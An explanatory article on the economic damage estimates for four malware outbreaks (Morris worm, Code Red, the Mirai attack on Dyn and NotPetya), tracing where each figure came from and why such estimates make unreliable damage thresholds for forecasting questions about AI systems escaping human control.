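# Economic damage estimates for malware outbreaks and their use as thresholds in AI forecasting questions

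## The four outbreaks and what a damage threshold is

Malware is software written to disrupt, damage or take over other people's computers. After a large outbreak, a researcher, consulting firm, government or newspaper usually publishes an estimate of its cost. Any such estimate is a damage figure. It may cover only the hours technicians spent cleaning machines, or it may include the profits firms lost worldwide.

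Damage figures are also used in forecasting about artificial intelligence. To learn how likely AI systems are to escape human control, people write questions about whether such a system will cause, say, $100 million or $1 billion in damage by a certain year, and forecasters estimate the probability. The sum in the question is a damage threshold, which is the least an event can cost for the answer to be yes. Damage figures for four malware outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 range from $100,000 to $10 billion, so they can be used to check which events would meet such a threshold and how reliably anyone could apply it.

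### The four outbreaks

The Morris worm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert T. Morris released it onto the internet, at that time a network of some 60,000 computers that served mainly researchers. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a user's help. This one got in through flaws in two common utility programs and by guessing passwords. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, it reportedly reached up to 6,000 computers, including machines at MIT, Berkeley and NASA's Ames Research Center. Morris meant it to infect each computer once, but a bug let it copy itself hundreds of times over and crash its hosts, as Rhodes (2001), in *Information Security*, told a House subcommittee. It destroyed no files. The sites lost computing time and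 staff time, and most of them were rid of it within two days. (GAO calls the program a virus, in deference to popular use; strictly, a virus needs some human action, usually unwitting, in order to spread.)

Code Red was a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software in the summer of 2001. The first version, of 12 July, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A second version used a different random list on each machine, and on 19 July Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), detected more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours, most of them in homes and small businesses. On some servers the worm added the words "Hacked by Chinese" to web pages. Its author had also programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th of each month, a denial-of-service attack meant to keep real users from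 reaching the site, and the White House had to change the site's numerical address. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but CAIDA, the San Diego research centre that tracked it, warned that the machine could be reinfected immediately. The usual damage figure for Code Red also includes CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that began to exploit the same flaw on 4 August and left a back door on the servers it entered.

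On 21 October 2016 a denial-of-service attack struck Dyn, a New Hampshire company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The attackers used a botnet, a set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, which they had built with a variant of Mirai. The original Mirai spread by scanning the internet for devices such as home routers and cameras and trying 64 default combinations of login and password, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The attackers wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. Because many other companies relied on Dyn, Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix also became unreachable or only intermittently reachable for several hours. Dyn thought that perhaps 100,000 devices had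 taken part, according to AFP's *Maybe 100,000 hijacked devices used in cyber attack* (2016). Mirai in all its variants held over 600,000 devices at its peak.

NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017. Its makers had attached it to an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread well beyond its original target to companies around the world. It was a wiper, which is malware that makes data unrecoverable. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but its makers had designed it so that it could not decrypt the files even if the victim paid (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*). Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Most of the well-known victims were elsewhere, though, including the shipping company Maersk and, according to CNN (2018),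 the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez and FedEx. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its most important clinical systems for about a week.

The same malware can fit several of these terms. "Worm" describes how a program spreads, and "wiper" describes what it does to data. A botnet is a group of infected machines that an operator controls and can use for purposes such as denial-of-service attacks. Mirai, for example, was a worm that built botnets for denial-of-service attacks.

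The headline damage figures, in dollars of the time, are these:

| Outbreak | Date | What it was | Headline damage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | November 1988 | Worm | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Code Red | July and August 2001 | Worm with a built-in denial-of-service attack | $2.6 billion |
| Mirai attack on Dyn | October 2016 | Denial-of-service attack from a botnet | About $110 million, of uncertain origin |
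| NotPetya | June 2017 | Wiper that spread across networks | $10 billion |

The largest figure is 100,000 times the smallest, and the figures for the Morris worm alone vary by a factor of 100. Some accounts treat $10 billion as an upper limit for NotPetya. CyberScoop, a trade news site, wrote of "as much as $10 billion".

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is about a future event and must eventually have a definite answer. People forecast by submitting probabilities on a forecasting site or, on a prediction market, by trading contracts that pay out if the answer is yes. The resolution criteria are the written rules for settling the question, and the resolver is the person or panel who applies them. The closing date is the last day to enter a forecast. Resolution can come later because the evidence may take months or years to appear.

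The resolver's reading matters because it can change a forecaster's score. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will cause $100 million in damage by the end of 2030. If the question resolves no, her score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it resolves yes, her score is 0.8² = 0.64, which is sixteen times worse. If an incident happens but its cost is disputed, the same forecast could get either score, depending on which damage figure the resolver picks. A question is misresolved when its resolution differs from the one its criteria would give if everyone knew the loss they define. Misresolution gives better scores to less accurate forecasters and misleads anyone who later consults the question to learn whether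 a serious incident took place.

Writers of AI forecasting questions use monetary damage thresholds because loss of control is hard to observe from outside. Loss of control roughly means that an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators authorised and that they cannot stop it promptly, though definitions vary between questions. The developer may be the only party that knows what happened, and may not disclose it. Even with the logs, two careful people could disagree about whether a system broke its instructions or followed bad ones, or about how soon "promptly" is.

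A dollar threshold seems to avoid these disputes. It puts different harms on one scale, so a halted port and an emptied bank account can both count. It also screens out the small mishaps that any widely used software produces. A question writer can ask the same question at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to see how fast the probabilities fall as the threshold rises. Once there is a damage figure, comparing it with the threshold takes no judgement.

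Damage figures are hard to get because no institution routinely measures the harm from malware outbreaks. By contrast, a question about tomorrow's temperature can rest on a named weather station's reading, and one about a share price on the exchange's closing price. Institutions measure both every day by a fixed method, whether or not anyone is forecasting them. GAO found that nobody had made an official estimate even of how many computers the Morris worm had infected, partly because no organisation had the job of collecting the information. Whoever resolves a question with a dollar threshold will therefore usually be relying on an estimate rather than a measurement.

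### One outage, four totals

Damage estimates can disagree because of factual errors, but even estimates with the facts right can disagree if they use "damage" to mean different sums.

Alder Components, an invented firm, makes brake parts for two carmakers. A wiper infects its network and shuts the factory for ten days. Alder spends $40 million on cleaning and replacing its computers and loses $80 million in profit on the parts it could not make. Its direct loss, meaning what the attacked party itself loses through clean-up, replacement and interrupted business, is $120 million. This is a gross figure, before subtracting any insurance payout.

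Alder is insured against such attacks. The firm bears the first $20 million of a loss, and the insurer pays up to $75 million of the rest. Here the rest is $100 million, so the insurer pays the full $75 million. This is the insured loss, the part of the loss that insurers pay or expect to pay. Alder's loss net of insurance is $120 million minus $75 million, or $45 million.

Meanwhile the carmakers have no brakes to fit, so their assembly lines stop and they lose a combined $160 million in profit. This is indirect loss, which is what others lose because the attacked party stopped working. Direct and indirect loss total $280 million.

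So the same outage cost $45 million, $75 million, $120 million or $280 million, and none of these totals is a mistake. The first is the loss Alder's owners bear, and the second is what an insurance analyst would record. Alder would probably give $120 million if a reporter asked what the attack had cost it, and an economist studying the car industry would want the $280 million. A question with a $100 million threshold and no further definition would resolve yes only under the two larger totals.

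Someone who finds the insurer's $75 million in one article and Alder's $120 million in another could easily add them to get a fifth total, $195 million. That total really is wrong, because it counts the $75 million twice. Gross loss is the more natural reading of "damage", since insurance moves a loss from one party to another without reducing the overall loss (Alder's $45 million and the insurer's $75 million add up to the same $120 million). But criteria that say only "damage" do not require that reading.

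Indirect loss is the hardest of these to estimate, and it can be the largest. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) examines how the effects of what it calls the most damaging cyberattack in history spread through supply chains. It found that disruption passed from the firms directly hit to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Similarly, in Alder's case, the carmakers' $160 million loss might shrink to almost nothing if they had a second source of brakes, even though the wiper had done the same things to the same computers. Whether an outbreak crosses a threshold that includes indirect loss therefore depends partly on whether the victims' customers have other suppliers.

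Losses also take time to become known. On the first day Alder knows only that its screens are dark. The clean-up bills arrive over weeks, the lost profit appears in the next quarterly accounts, and the insurer may dispute the claim for years. More than three years after the NotPetya attack, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. A resolver could have used that statement in 2021, but not at the end of 2017.

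### A number that two resolvers would accept

A damage threshold works only if two resolvers applying the same criteria independently would agree on whether the loss exceeded it. If every defensible total is far above the threshold, or every one is far below it, the question can be resolved safely even if the resolvers disagree about the exact loss. All four totals for Alder's outage, for example, are above $10 million and below $1 billion.

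A threshold is hard to apply when defensible damage estimates fall on both sides of it. Suppose a question had asked whether the Morris worm caused at least $1 million in damage. The published range runs from $100,000 to $10 million. A resolver who wants proof that the loss reached the threshold would say no, while another using the same source might average the two ends, get $5.05 million, and say yes. The Dyn attack poses a different problem. Its headline figure of about $110 million exceeds a $100 million threshold, but a true loss one-tenth lower would fall short, and the figure's origin is too uncertain to rule out an error of that size.

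## How the Morris worm was given a range of $100,000 to $10 million

The range comes from a single page of GAO's June 1989 report. GAO attributed it to an unnamed Harvard University researcher and did not explain how he had reached it. A House subcommittee chairman had asked GAO to describe the incident, examine the internet's security and explain what might hinder a prosecution, but not to estimate the damage. GAO wrote only a few sentences about the losses, noting that there was no count of infected machines and that the staff time spent on the worm probably differed at each site.

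GAO's researcher was almost certainly Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and systems administrator who had earlier tracked down the hacker Markus Hess. His workplace, method and number all match GAO's description. GAO said its researcher had queried users over the internet and believed the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. Stoll wrote in his book *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) that he had surveyed the network and found 2,000 computers infected within fifteen hours. Four weeks before GAO published, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Technology and the Law (1989) listed him as a witness on computer viruses, with the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics as his affiliation.

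### Six thousand computers

Stoll's count was much lower than the newspapers' figure of about 6,000 infected computers. GAO traced that figure to MIT, where someone had reportedly estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the institute's machines. Someone then applied that share to the whole network of about 60,000 computers. Paul Graham, a Harvard student who knew Morris, later said he was there when the statistic was made up. He remembered someone guessing the size of the network and guessing that the worm might have infected a tenth of it.

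MIT alone was a poor sample of the network because, as GAO pointed out, other sites did not all have its proportion of vulnerable machines. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), whose team at MIT took the worm apart, reported in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that it attacked only Sun and VAX computers. A department that had bought Suns could therefore lose most of its machines while a neighboring department with neither type lost none. Infection also depended on settings, since one of the worm's ways in was a debugging option in the mail program sendmail. Berkeley and Sun supplied the program with that option switched on, but MIT's Project Athena had deliberately switched it off. The infection rate therefore probably varied even within MIT.

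The figure of 60,000 was also approximate. GAO reported that a network database listed about 20,000 host computers in early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989, so the total was growing fast when the worm struck. Stoll based his count on asking people at many sites what had happened to them, which is better evidence than one university's infection rate, but GAO did not report how many people he asked or how many replied.

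The 6,000 figure is still repeated, often as a percentage. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) and, more recently, Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* both stated as fact that the worm infected 10 percent of the Net. That percentage is just MIT's 10% again (6,000 divided by 60,000), though a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement that confirms the 6,000. The FBI's thirty-year retrospective, *The Morris Worm*, is more careful and calls the 6,000 an estimate.

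### What each end of the range implies

GAO followed Stoll's range with two laboratories' estimates of their own losses. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500, and the Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put its loss at $100,000. Both attributed the loss mainly to staff time. Together the two losses come to $172,500, which is more than the $100,000 at the bottom of Stoll's range for the entire network. So either $100,000 is too low or the laboratories counted costs that Stoll's lower figure leaves out, such as wages they would have paid anyway.

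The top of the range is harder to rule out. Reaching $10 million would take 100 sites with losses as large as Livermore's. GAO called Livermore and Ames major sites, and many of the others must have had fewer machines to clean. But the internet connected more than 500 networks at the time, and the worm reached most of the country's main research centres. A total of $10 million looks high for clean-up alone, but nobody collected the site figures needed to check it.

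Dividing each end of the range by the number of infected machines gives the average cost of an infection:

| Infected machines | Cost per machine if the total was $100,000 | Cost per machine if the total was $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Stoll's low count) | $100 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 (Stoll's high count) | $33 | $3,333 |
| 6,000 (the press count) | $17 | $1,667 |

Suppose an hour of a technician's time cost $20, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic. Then $33 pays for an hour and forty minutes. That might be enough for a lucky site, because shutting a computer down killed the copy of the worm running on it, but it is low for an average because machines kept getting reinfected. $10,000 pays for 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks on one computer, which is not believable for a worm that most sites had removed within two days.

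Stoll wrote that removing the worm often took two days. If that means sixteen working hours per machine, each infection cost $320 at the assumed rate of $20 an hour, and his figure of 2,000 machines gives a total of $640,000. At $40 an hour, to cover overheads as well as wages, the total is $1.28 million, so changing the rate alone moves the outbreak past a $1 million threshold.

The table also shows that most of the uncertainty is in the cost per machine. Stoll's high count is three times his low count, but his high cost is 100 times his low cost. Even if the lowest cost goes with the lowest count and the highest cost with the highest count, the cost per machine ranges from $100 to $3,333, a factor of 33. An exact count of infected machines would therefore have left most of the range in place. People lacked a record of the hours they had spent and a rule for pricing them.

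*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision that upheld Morris's conviction, put the estimated cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. An installation is a site, such as a university or a military base, and could have many machines. Berkeley alone had more than 2,000 host computers. Multiplying the court's range by 6,000 infected computers, which gives $1.2 million to $318 million, is therefore meaningless. The decision doesn't give a total, the number of installations, or who made the estimates. Its upper figure is also lower than what Ames and Livermore reported, which suggests that the court relied on other sites or on a narrower way of counting.

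### McAfee's $97 million

The highest estimate from the time came from John McAfee, a consultant who directed the Computer Virus Industry Association. Later in November 1988 he told reporters that the worm had done at least $97 million of damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Damage From Computer Virus Set at $97 Million*. He called his calculations "very conservative" and thought the real cost was probably well over $100 million. His association consisted of eleven companies that sold antivirus software, so its members stood to gain from a high estimate. McAfee gave enough of his inputs to check some of the arithmetic.

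McAfee said that the worm had affected 85,000 systems and infected 7.3% of them, or about 6,200. Computers had been out of action for 2.076 million machine hours. He put the cost of that downtime at $41.5 million, almost exactly $20 an hour, and added $29.4 million for lost productivity. These two items come to $70.9 million. The newspaper did not itemise the other $26.1 million, but it was presumably for the labour and computing time spent finding and removing the worm, which McAfee also mentioned.

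McAfee's total is so large because of the machine hours. They average about 24 hours for each of the 85,000 systems, so he was evidently charging for a full day on every one, although more than nine in ten were never infected. Divided among the infected computers alone, the hours would come to about 335 each, or two weeks of continuous downtime, which is far longer than the outbreak lasted at most sites.

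It makes some sense to count uninfected machines, because many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves or to stop the spread, and their users lost electronic mail and access to computers elsewhere. GAO heard that some sites had still not reconnected their computers almost a month later. But a disconnected computer can still run its own programs, so charging its full hourly value overstates the loss. Charging around the clock also counts the night, when fewer people would have been using the machines.

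Some of the inputs are doubtful however damage is defined. The 85,000 affected systems outnumber the roughly 60,000 computers that Eichin and Rochlis gave for the whole internet. McAfee also said that 90% of the networks had closed for an average of 16 hours and that half the networks had been down for 36 hours or more. The second figure implies an average of at least 18 hours across all the networks, so the two statements cannot both be right if they describe the same downtime. The reporter may have misreported one of them, but a resolver would have only the article to rely on.

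McAfee's total is nearly ten times the top of Stoll's range and 970 times the bottom. Much of that gap exists because McAfee's total includes the cost of idle time on computers that were never infected, which may or may not belong in a damage figure.

### How GAO came to be credited with $100 million

Readers today often find these estimates in secondary sources, which can attribute them to the wrong source. In *The NSA versus Morris*, a post for the security company Bitdefender, Botezatu (2008) wrote that the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, put the damage at $10 million to $100 million. GAO's account of the losses contains no such range. The post's lower bound of $10 million is the upper bound of Stoll's estimate.

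Botezatu did not say where he found the figures. He, or someone he relied on, may have combined the top of Stoll's range with McAfee's total of about $100 million and attributed the result to GAO. The post's headline omitted the range and gave the damage as $100 million.

An error like this could decide a forecasting question. Suppose the criteria required damage of at least $10 million according to a government agency. A resolver who trusted the post would say yes, since even its low end meets the threshold. A resolver who read GAO's report would have good reason to say no, because $10 million appears there only as the upper limit of an outside researcher's estimate. The FBI's retrospective is closer to the original. It describes the damage as hard to quantify, with estimates that started at $100,000 and rose into the millions.

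### A threshold of $1,000

Morris's prosecutors also had to meet a damage threshold. They charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a federal law that made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby damage information or prevent authorised use. One way to complete the offence was to cause one or more others a loss "aggregating $1,000 or more" within a year, as the Second Circuit quoted the statute. The House Judiciary Committee had called this a "$1,000 threshold damage level".

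The data could not settle whether the worm cost $1 million, but they were more than enough to show that it cost at least $1,000, the legal threshold. The law let prosecutors add together the losses of different victims, so they needed only enough losses to reach the threshold, not a total for the network. Five sites with losses of $200 each, the bottom of the court's range, would have been enough. Livermore's estimate alone was $100,000, which would have been ten times the threshold even if the true loss were a tenth of that.

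The appeal was about other parts of the law. Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss, but the judges held that intending to access the computers was enough. He also argued that he had at most exceeded his access, not acted "without authorization", because he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were all on the network. The court rejected this too, because he had used holes in the mail and directory programs to enter machines where he had no account. In 1989 GAO had already warned that the Act left important terms undefined, and that a worm that merely slowed a computer might not count as preventing its authorised use.

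The appeal did not concern the amount of the loss. If Congress had set the law's loss threshold at $1 million instead of $1,000, prosecutors would have needed ten sites with losses as large as Livermore's, or a witness willing to defend an estimate for the whole network.

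## How Code Red was priced at $2.6 billion

Thirteen years after the Morris worm, estimating the cost of an outbreak had become routine. Computer Economics, a research firm in Carlsbad, California, published worldwide totals for each large virus or worm, and newspapers and government officials repeated them. The firm put the cost of Code Red, including CodeRedII, at $2.6 billion.

### Machines times cost per machine

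Michael Erbschloe, the firm's vice-president of research, explained the method to IT World Canada, a trade news site, in August 2001, while the worms were still spreading. The firm first read news reports and expert analyses and settled on a "consensus" number of affected computers. It then multiplied that number by an average cost of cleaning up a server, which it took from data it had collected before the outbreak. Erbschloe put this cost at $300 to more than $1,000 per server. The firm also added the value of the work that users and technical staff lost. As a formula:

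total = machines affected × (clean-up cost per machine + lost productivity per machine)

The count was therefore second-hand, and the prices were older than the worm. Old prices are a reasonable starting point if the new victims resemble the earlier ones, and they let the firm publish a total within days. They also mean that the total rises whenever the consensus count does, as it did all through August:

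| Date of report | Infected machines | Total | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 August 2001 | 360,000 | $1.2 billion | $3,333 |
| August 2001 | 760,000 | $2.05 billion | $2,697 |
| 29 August 2001 | 975,000 | $2.4 billion | $2,462 |
| 1 September 2001 | About 1 million | $2.6 billion | $2,600 |

The first row comes from MacTech's *Code Red damages top US$1 billion*, which did not name the estimator. The estimator was probably Computer Economics, because the article's figures for the earlier viruses Melissa and the Love Bug are close to that firm's own. The third row comes from Rhodes's testimony to Congress, and the last from StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001). The average damage per machine hardly changed between the second row and the last, so nearly all of the extra $550 million came from a higher count of machines.

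### A clean-up bill that fell

The average hides a large change in what the firm thought the money had gone on. IT World Canada gave the parts of the August estimate, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm that runs a news service, gave the parts of the final one:

| | August, 760,000 machines | Final, about 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | $1.29 billion ($1,697 each) | $1.1 billion ($1,100 each) |
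| Lost productivity | $716 million ($942 each) | $1.5 billion ($1,500 each) |

(The two August parts add up to $2.006 billion, about $44 million less than the $2.05 billion the firm announced.)

The clean-up estimate fell by $190 million and the lost-productivity estimate more than doubled, while the number of infected machines rose by almost a third. Total spending on clean-up can't actually have fallen, because companies don't get back money they have already spent. At the August cost per machine, a million machines would have cost $1.70 billion to clean and $0.94 billion in lost productivity. The final estimate is $0.60 billion lower for clean-up and $0.56 billion higher for productivity. These differences almost cancel, as one would expect if the firm had moved some technicians' hours from clean-up to lost productivity. Neither news report includes an explanation for the change.

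This revision left the total unchanged but lowered the estimate of clean-up costs. A forecasting question that counted only clean-up costs, with a threshold of $1.2 billion, would have resolved yes in August and no a few weeks later.

According to Pinsent Masons, the final clean-up figure of $1.1 billion also included inspecting more than 8 million servers, most of which the worm never entered, to see whether they needed Microsoft's patch for the flaw. That total is consistent with very different splits between cleaning and inspection. If cleaning each of a million infected servers cost $300, the bottom of Erbschloe's range, $800 million would remain for inspections, or about $100 each. Inspections would then make up nearly three-quarters of the clean-up bill. If cleaning cost $1,000 per server, only $100 million would remain, or about $12.50 per inspection.

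Some of the productivity part may be indirect loss, since it included harm to customers as well as the time of users and staff. The published figures do not separate the two.

### What CAIDA measured

Moore and colleagues at CAIDA had a far better way of counting infected machines. They monitored a block of about one in every 256 possible internet addresses, which contained no computers the worm could infect. Each machine infected with the second version of Code Red tried about 11 random addresses a second, so it tried one in the block about every 23 seconds on average. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to addresses where no computer existed.

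By this count, Code Red infected 359,104 machines on 19 July 2001. At the final average of $2,600 per machine, the damage comes to about $0.93 billion, which is a little over a third of the published $2.6 billion and just below a $1 billion threshold.

CAIDA's count is too limited to make $0.93 billion the corrected cost of Code Red. It covers one version of the worm on a single day, and Moore and colleagues described it as a lower bound because they saw only a sample of the worm's probes. Several infected machines could also share one public address and be counted as one. The worm started spreading again on 1 August, when the researchers saw about 275,000 infected addresses, though many must have belonged to machines they had already counted in July. CodeRedII followed three days later, and the researchers could not distinguish its victims from Code Red's in most of their data.

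The multiplication also assumes that every cost shrinks in proportion to the number of infected machines, but the cost of inspections doesn't, because owners had to check their servers whether the worm had infected 359,000 machines or a million. This may be why the estimate that MacTech reported, which used almost exactly CAIDA's count, came to $1.2 billion rather than $0.93 billion.

CAIDA's later data doesn't support the figure of one million infected machines either. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw about two million different addresses spreading the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Much of the gap arose because internet providers often give a customer's computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected computer can appear in the data many times. On some small networks, the researchers found fifteen times as many infected addresses over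 the fortnight as they ever saw at once. They concluded that a count of addresses becomes unreliable after about 24 hours. At $2,600 each, 143,000 machines would cost $372 million and two million would cost $5.2 billion. The lower figure leaves out infected machines that were switched off or already repaired, and the higher one counts many machines repeatedly.

CAIDA's data also raises doubts about the price per machine, for which Computer Economics used the cost of cleaning a server. Code Red attacked web-server software, but Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Companies don't usually switch off their web servers at night. From the machines' names, the researchers could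 identify only 0.5% as web servers, although more than half had no name on record.

This matters most for lost productivity, which makes up $1,500 of the $2,600. Suppose an hour of work is worth $50. If a server that 30 people rely on stops for an hour, the loss is $1,500. A desktop's only user would have to be idle for 30 hours to lose the same amount. That is unlikely with the original Code Red, since a restart removed it.

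CodeRedII was harder to remove, because someone could have used its back door to install other programs. Rhodes advised owners to reformat the hard drive and reinstall all the software. The average clean-up cost therefore depends heavily on how many machines had each worm. The security company Arbor Networks recorded three CodeRedII probes for every Code Red probe, but Moore and colleagues expected that ratio to vary widely between networks, since CodeRedII mostly probed addresses close to that of the infected machine.

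News reports were a weak source for estimating the damage. IT World Canada reported that home users had largely escaped. It quoted a spokesman for the owner of Road Runner, a cable internet provider, who said the worm had affected fewer than 1,000 of its 1.2 million residential customers. CAIDA had recorded 5,862 infected addresses under Road Runner's domain name on 19 July alone. A few may have belonged to businesses, but the company had an incentive to play the problem down. A "consensus" drawn from news reports would have included statements like the spokesman's.

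The total could also be too low. The worm's probes crashed or restarted some routers, modems and printers that it could not infect. Rhodes mentioned reports that Code Red had interrupted high-speed internet service from the telephone company Qwest and delayed FedEx deliveries. A total based on infected machines could easily miss such losses, especially those of people whose own computers were not infected.

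### A measured count beside a borrowed sum

The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001) announced CAIDA's count on 24 July, about a week before the $1.2 billion estimate appeared with a count of 360,000 servers. The estimators probably started from CAIDA's count and raised it as the worms kept spreading.

In the abstract of their 2002 paper, Moore and colleagues put the cost of the epidemic at more than $2.6 billion without saying who had made the estimate. The sentence before it gives the number of infected computers as 359,000, so a reader could easily suppose that the researchers had worked out the cost from their own count. That would imply a cost of more than $7,200 per machine, nearly three times what Computer Economics had assumed.

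The CAIDA paper cites a Computer Economics press release for the $2.6 billion, but describes the figure as the cost of "recovering from" the worms, although the firm had attributed more than half of it to lost productivity. CAIDA measured the infection carefully, but its measurements are not evidence for or against the cost estimate, so anyone who cites the paper for the $2.6 billion is relying on the press release.

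Government testimony became a second respectable source for the estimate. Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told the House subcommittee that Code Red had already cost more than $2.4 billion, and credited Computer Economics in a footnote. GAO had not done any costing of its own, so a resolver who cited his testimony as a government damage figure would still be relying on the firm's estimate.

A matching estimate from Mi2g, a British security firm that also published worldwide totals, may not be independent support for the Code Red figure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a 2004 report for the US Congress, compared Mi2g's figures with those of Computer Economics. Mi2g put Code Red at $2.62 billion, exactly the figure Computer Economics had published in *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002). Both firms also put the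 Love Bug at $8.75 billion. Such close agreement between two separate models would be surprising, particularly as the firms differed by a factor of 28 over a worm called SoBig. One firm may have used the other's figures, or both may have relied on the same reports.

By September 2003 Computer Economics had raised its Code Red figure to $2.75 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its figure for Nimda, another worm of 2001, rose much more over the same period, from $635 million to $1.5 billion. The same firm's estimate for Nimda would therefore have fallen short of a $1 billion threshold in January 2002 and passed it 20 months later.

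### Wages, patches and private data

The most basic complaint about these totals is that nobody outside the firm could check them. The Congressional Research Service found that Computer Economics gave its data only to subscribers and clients. Its model extrapolated to the whole world from information on those clients and other organisations, security surveys and other companies' reports, using assumptions that outside researchers could not examine. The Congressional Research Service also noted that both firms sold security services. As with McAfee's association in 1988, that gave them a reason to prefer high figures, though it does not show that they inflated any.

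Erbschloe's account to IT World Canada partly answers this. He said where the count came from, gave a range for the clean-up cost, and admitted that it was hard to tell how far the outbreak had spread. He also expected Code Red to cost less than the Love Bug, which suggests he wasn't just after the largest possible number. But his clean-up range of $300 to more than $1,000 is too wide to reproduce his total, and he did not explain how the firm priced lost productivity.

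Another dispute is whether salaried staff's time counts as a cost. On Slashdot, a technology discussion site, someone at a company with 60 employees wrote that Code Red had cost the company nothing, because it ran Unix and he had only noticed the worm in his logs. He put the cost of SirCam, an email virus from the same summer, at about $50 for the hour he spent updating four Windows machines. Another user asked whether the company would have paid him for that hour anyway, in which case it had spent nothing extra.

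Whether staff time spent on a worm is a real loss depends on what the staff would otherwise have done. If a technician spends a day removing a worm instead of upgrading the mail system, his employer pays the same wages but gets the upgrade a day late. His wage is a rough estimate of what that day's delay costs the employer. It overstates the loss if he would otherwise have had little to do, and could understate it if the upgrade was urgent. Computer Economics' headings suggest that it counted staff time as a cost in every case.

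The Unix company's cost of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Code Red could not infect its machines, so they would not have been among the million infected. It does show how much costs varied between firms, and therefore how much the total depends on whether the companies in the benchmark data were typical.

There is also a case for counting the cost of patching as damage, because many server owners evidently would not have patched when they did, and perhaps not at all, without the worm's second outbreak. The argument against counting it is that owners should have installed the patch anyway, since Microsoft had released it on 26 June, more than two weeks before the first version of the worm appeared. On that view, the worm only changed when they did the work. For CAIDA's follow-up survey, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day from 24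 July. Few owners were patching in late July, despite heavy news coverage, but the patched share rose from 32% to 64% after the worm began spreading again on 1 August.

This defence is weaker for the 8 million inspections. They included servers whose owners would have checked for the patch during ordinary maintenance, and the survey covered only machines that had already been infected. The firm did not publish the inspection cost separately, so critics cannot subtract it from the estimate.

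For its later report *Annual Worldwide Economic Damages from Malware Exceed $13 Billion* (2007), Computer Economics collected data more directly, by asking security professionals and managers what malware had cost their own organisations over the previous twelve months. Such a survey still requires extrapolation to everyone who did not answer, but the answers at least concern the year in question.

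### A worm with published inputs

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, published a damage model whose assumptions anyone could change. Their paper, *A Worst-Case Worm*, estimated the damage a hostile state could do to the United States with a worm that attacked Windows file sharing. Bekker (2004) reported in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* that they assumed 50 million infected computers. They thought this plausible because 8 million machines infected by the Blaster worm had contacted Microsoft for a removal tool, even though Microsoft had released a patch almost a month before Blaster appeared. The imagined worm would use flaws that had no patch.

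For each computer they counted lost productivity, repair time, lost data and damage to the machine. The worm would corrupt files, wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer. To check that software could overwrite the BIOS, they read the manuals for seven common BIOS systems and two motherboards, and found that all of them allowed it at their default settings. They left out effects on critical infrastructure, and also losses to anyone else, which they said people often grossly inflate. Their total is a direct loss in the terms used for Alder Components.

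Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, gave the range of their results as $52 billion to $103 billion. For 50 million computers, that is $1,040 to $2,060 each. The number of machines is fixed, so the whole range comes from changing the cost per machine.

Every extra $100 per machine adds $5 billion to the total. The table shows how much some changes to the inputs would add. The prices and probabilities are invented, with work again worth $50 an hour:

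| Change to the inputs | Added cost per machine | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs take two hours longer | $100 | $5 billion |
| Each user loses another eight-hour day | $400 | $20 billion |
| One machine in ten loses data worth $2,000 | $200 | $10 billion |
| One machine in ten needs a $300 motherboard | $30 | $1.5 billion |

One extra day of lost work adds more to the estimate than the destroyed data and motherboards combined. That makes lost work the input most worth questioning, especially since people whose computers are down can often do other work for a day.

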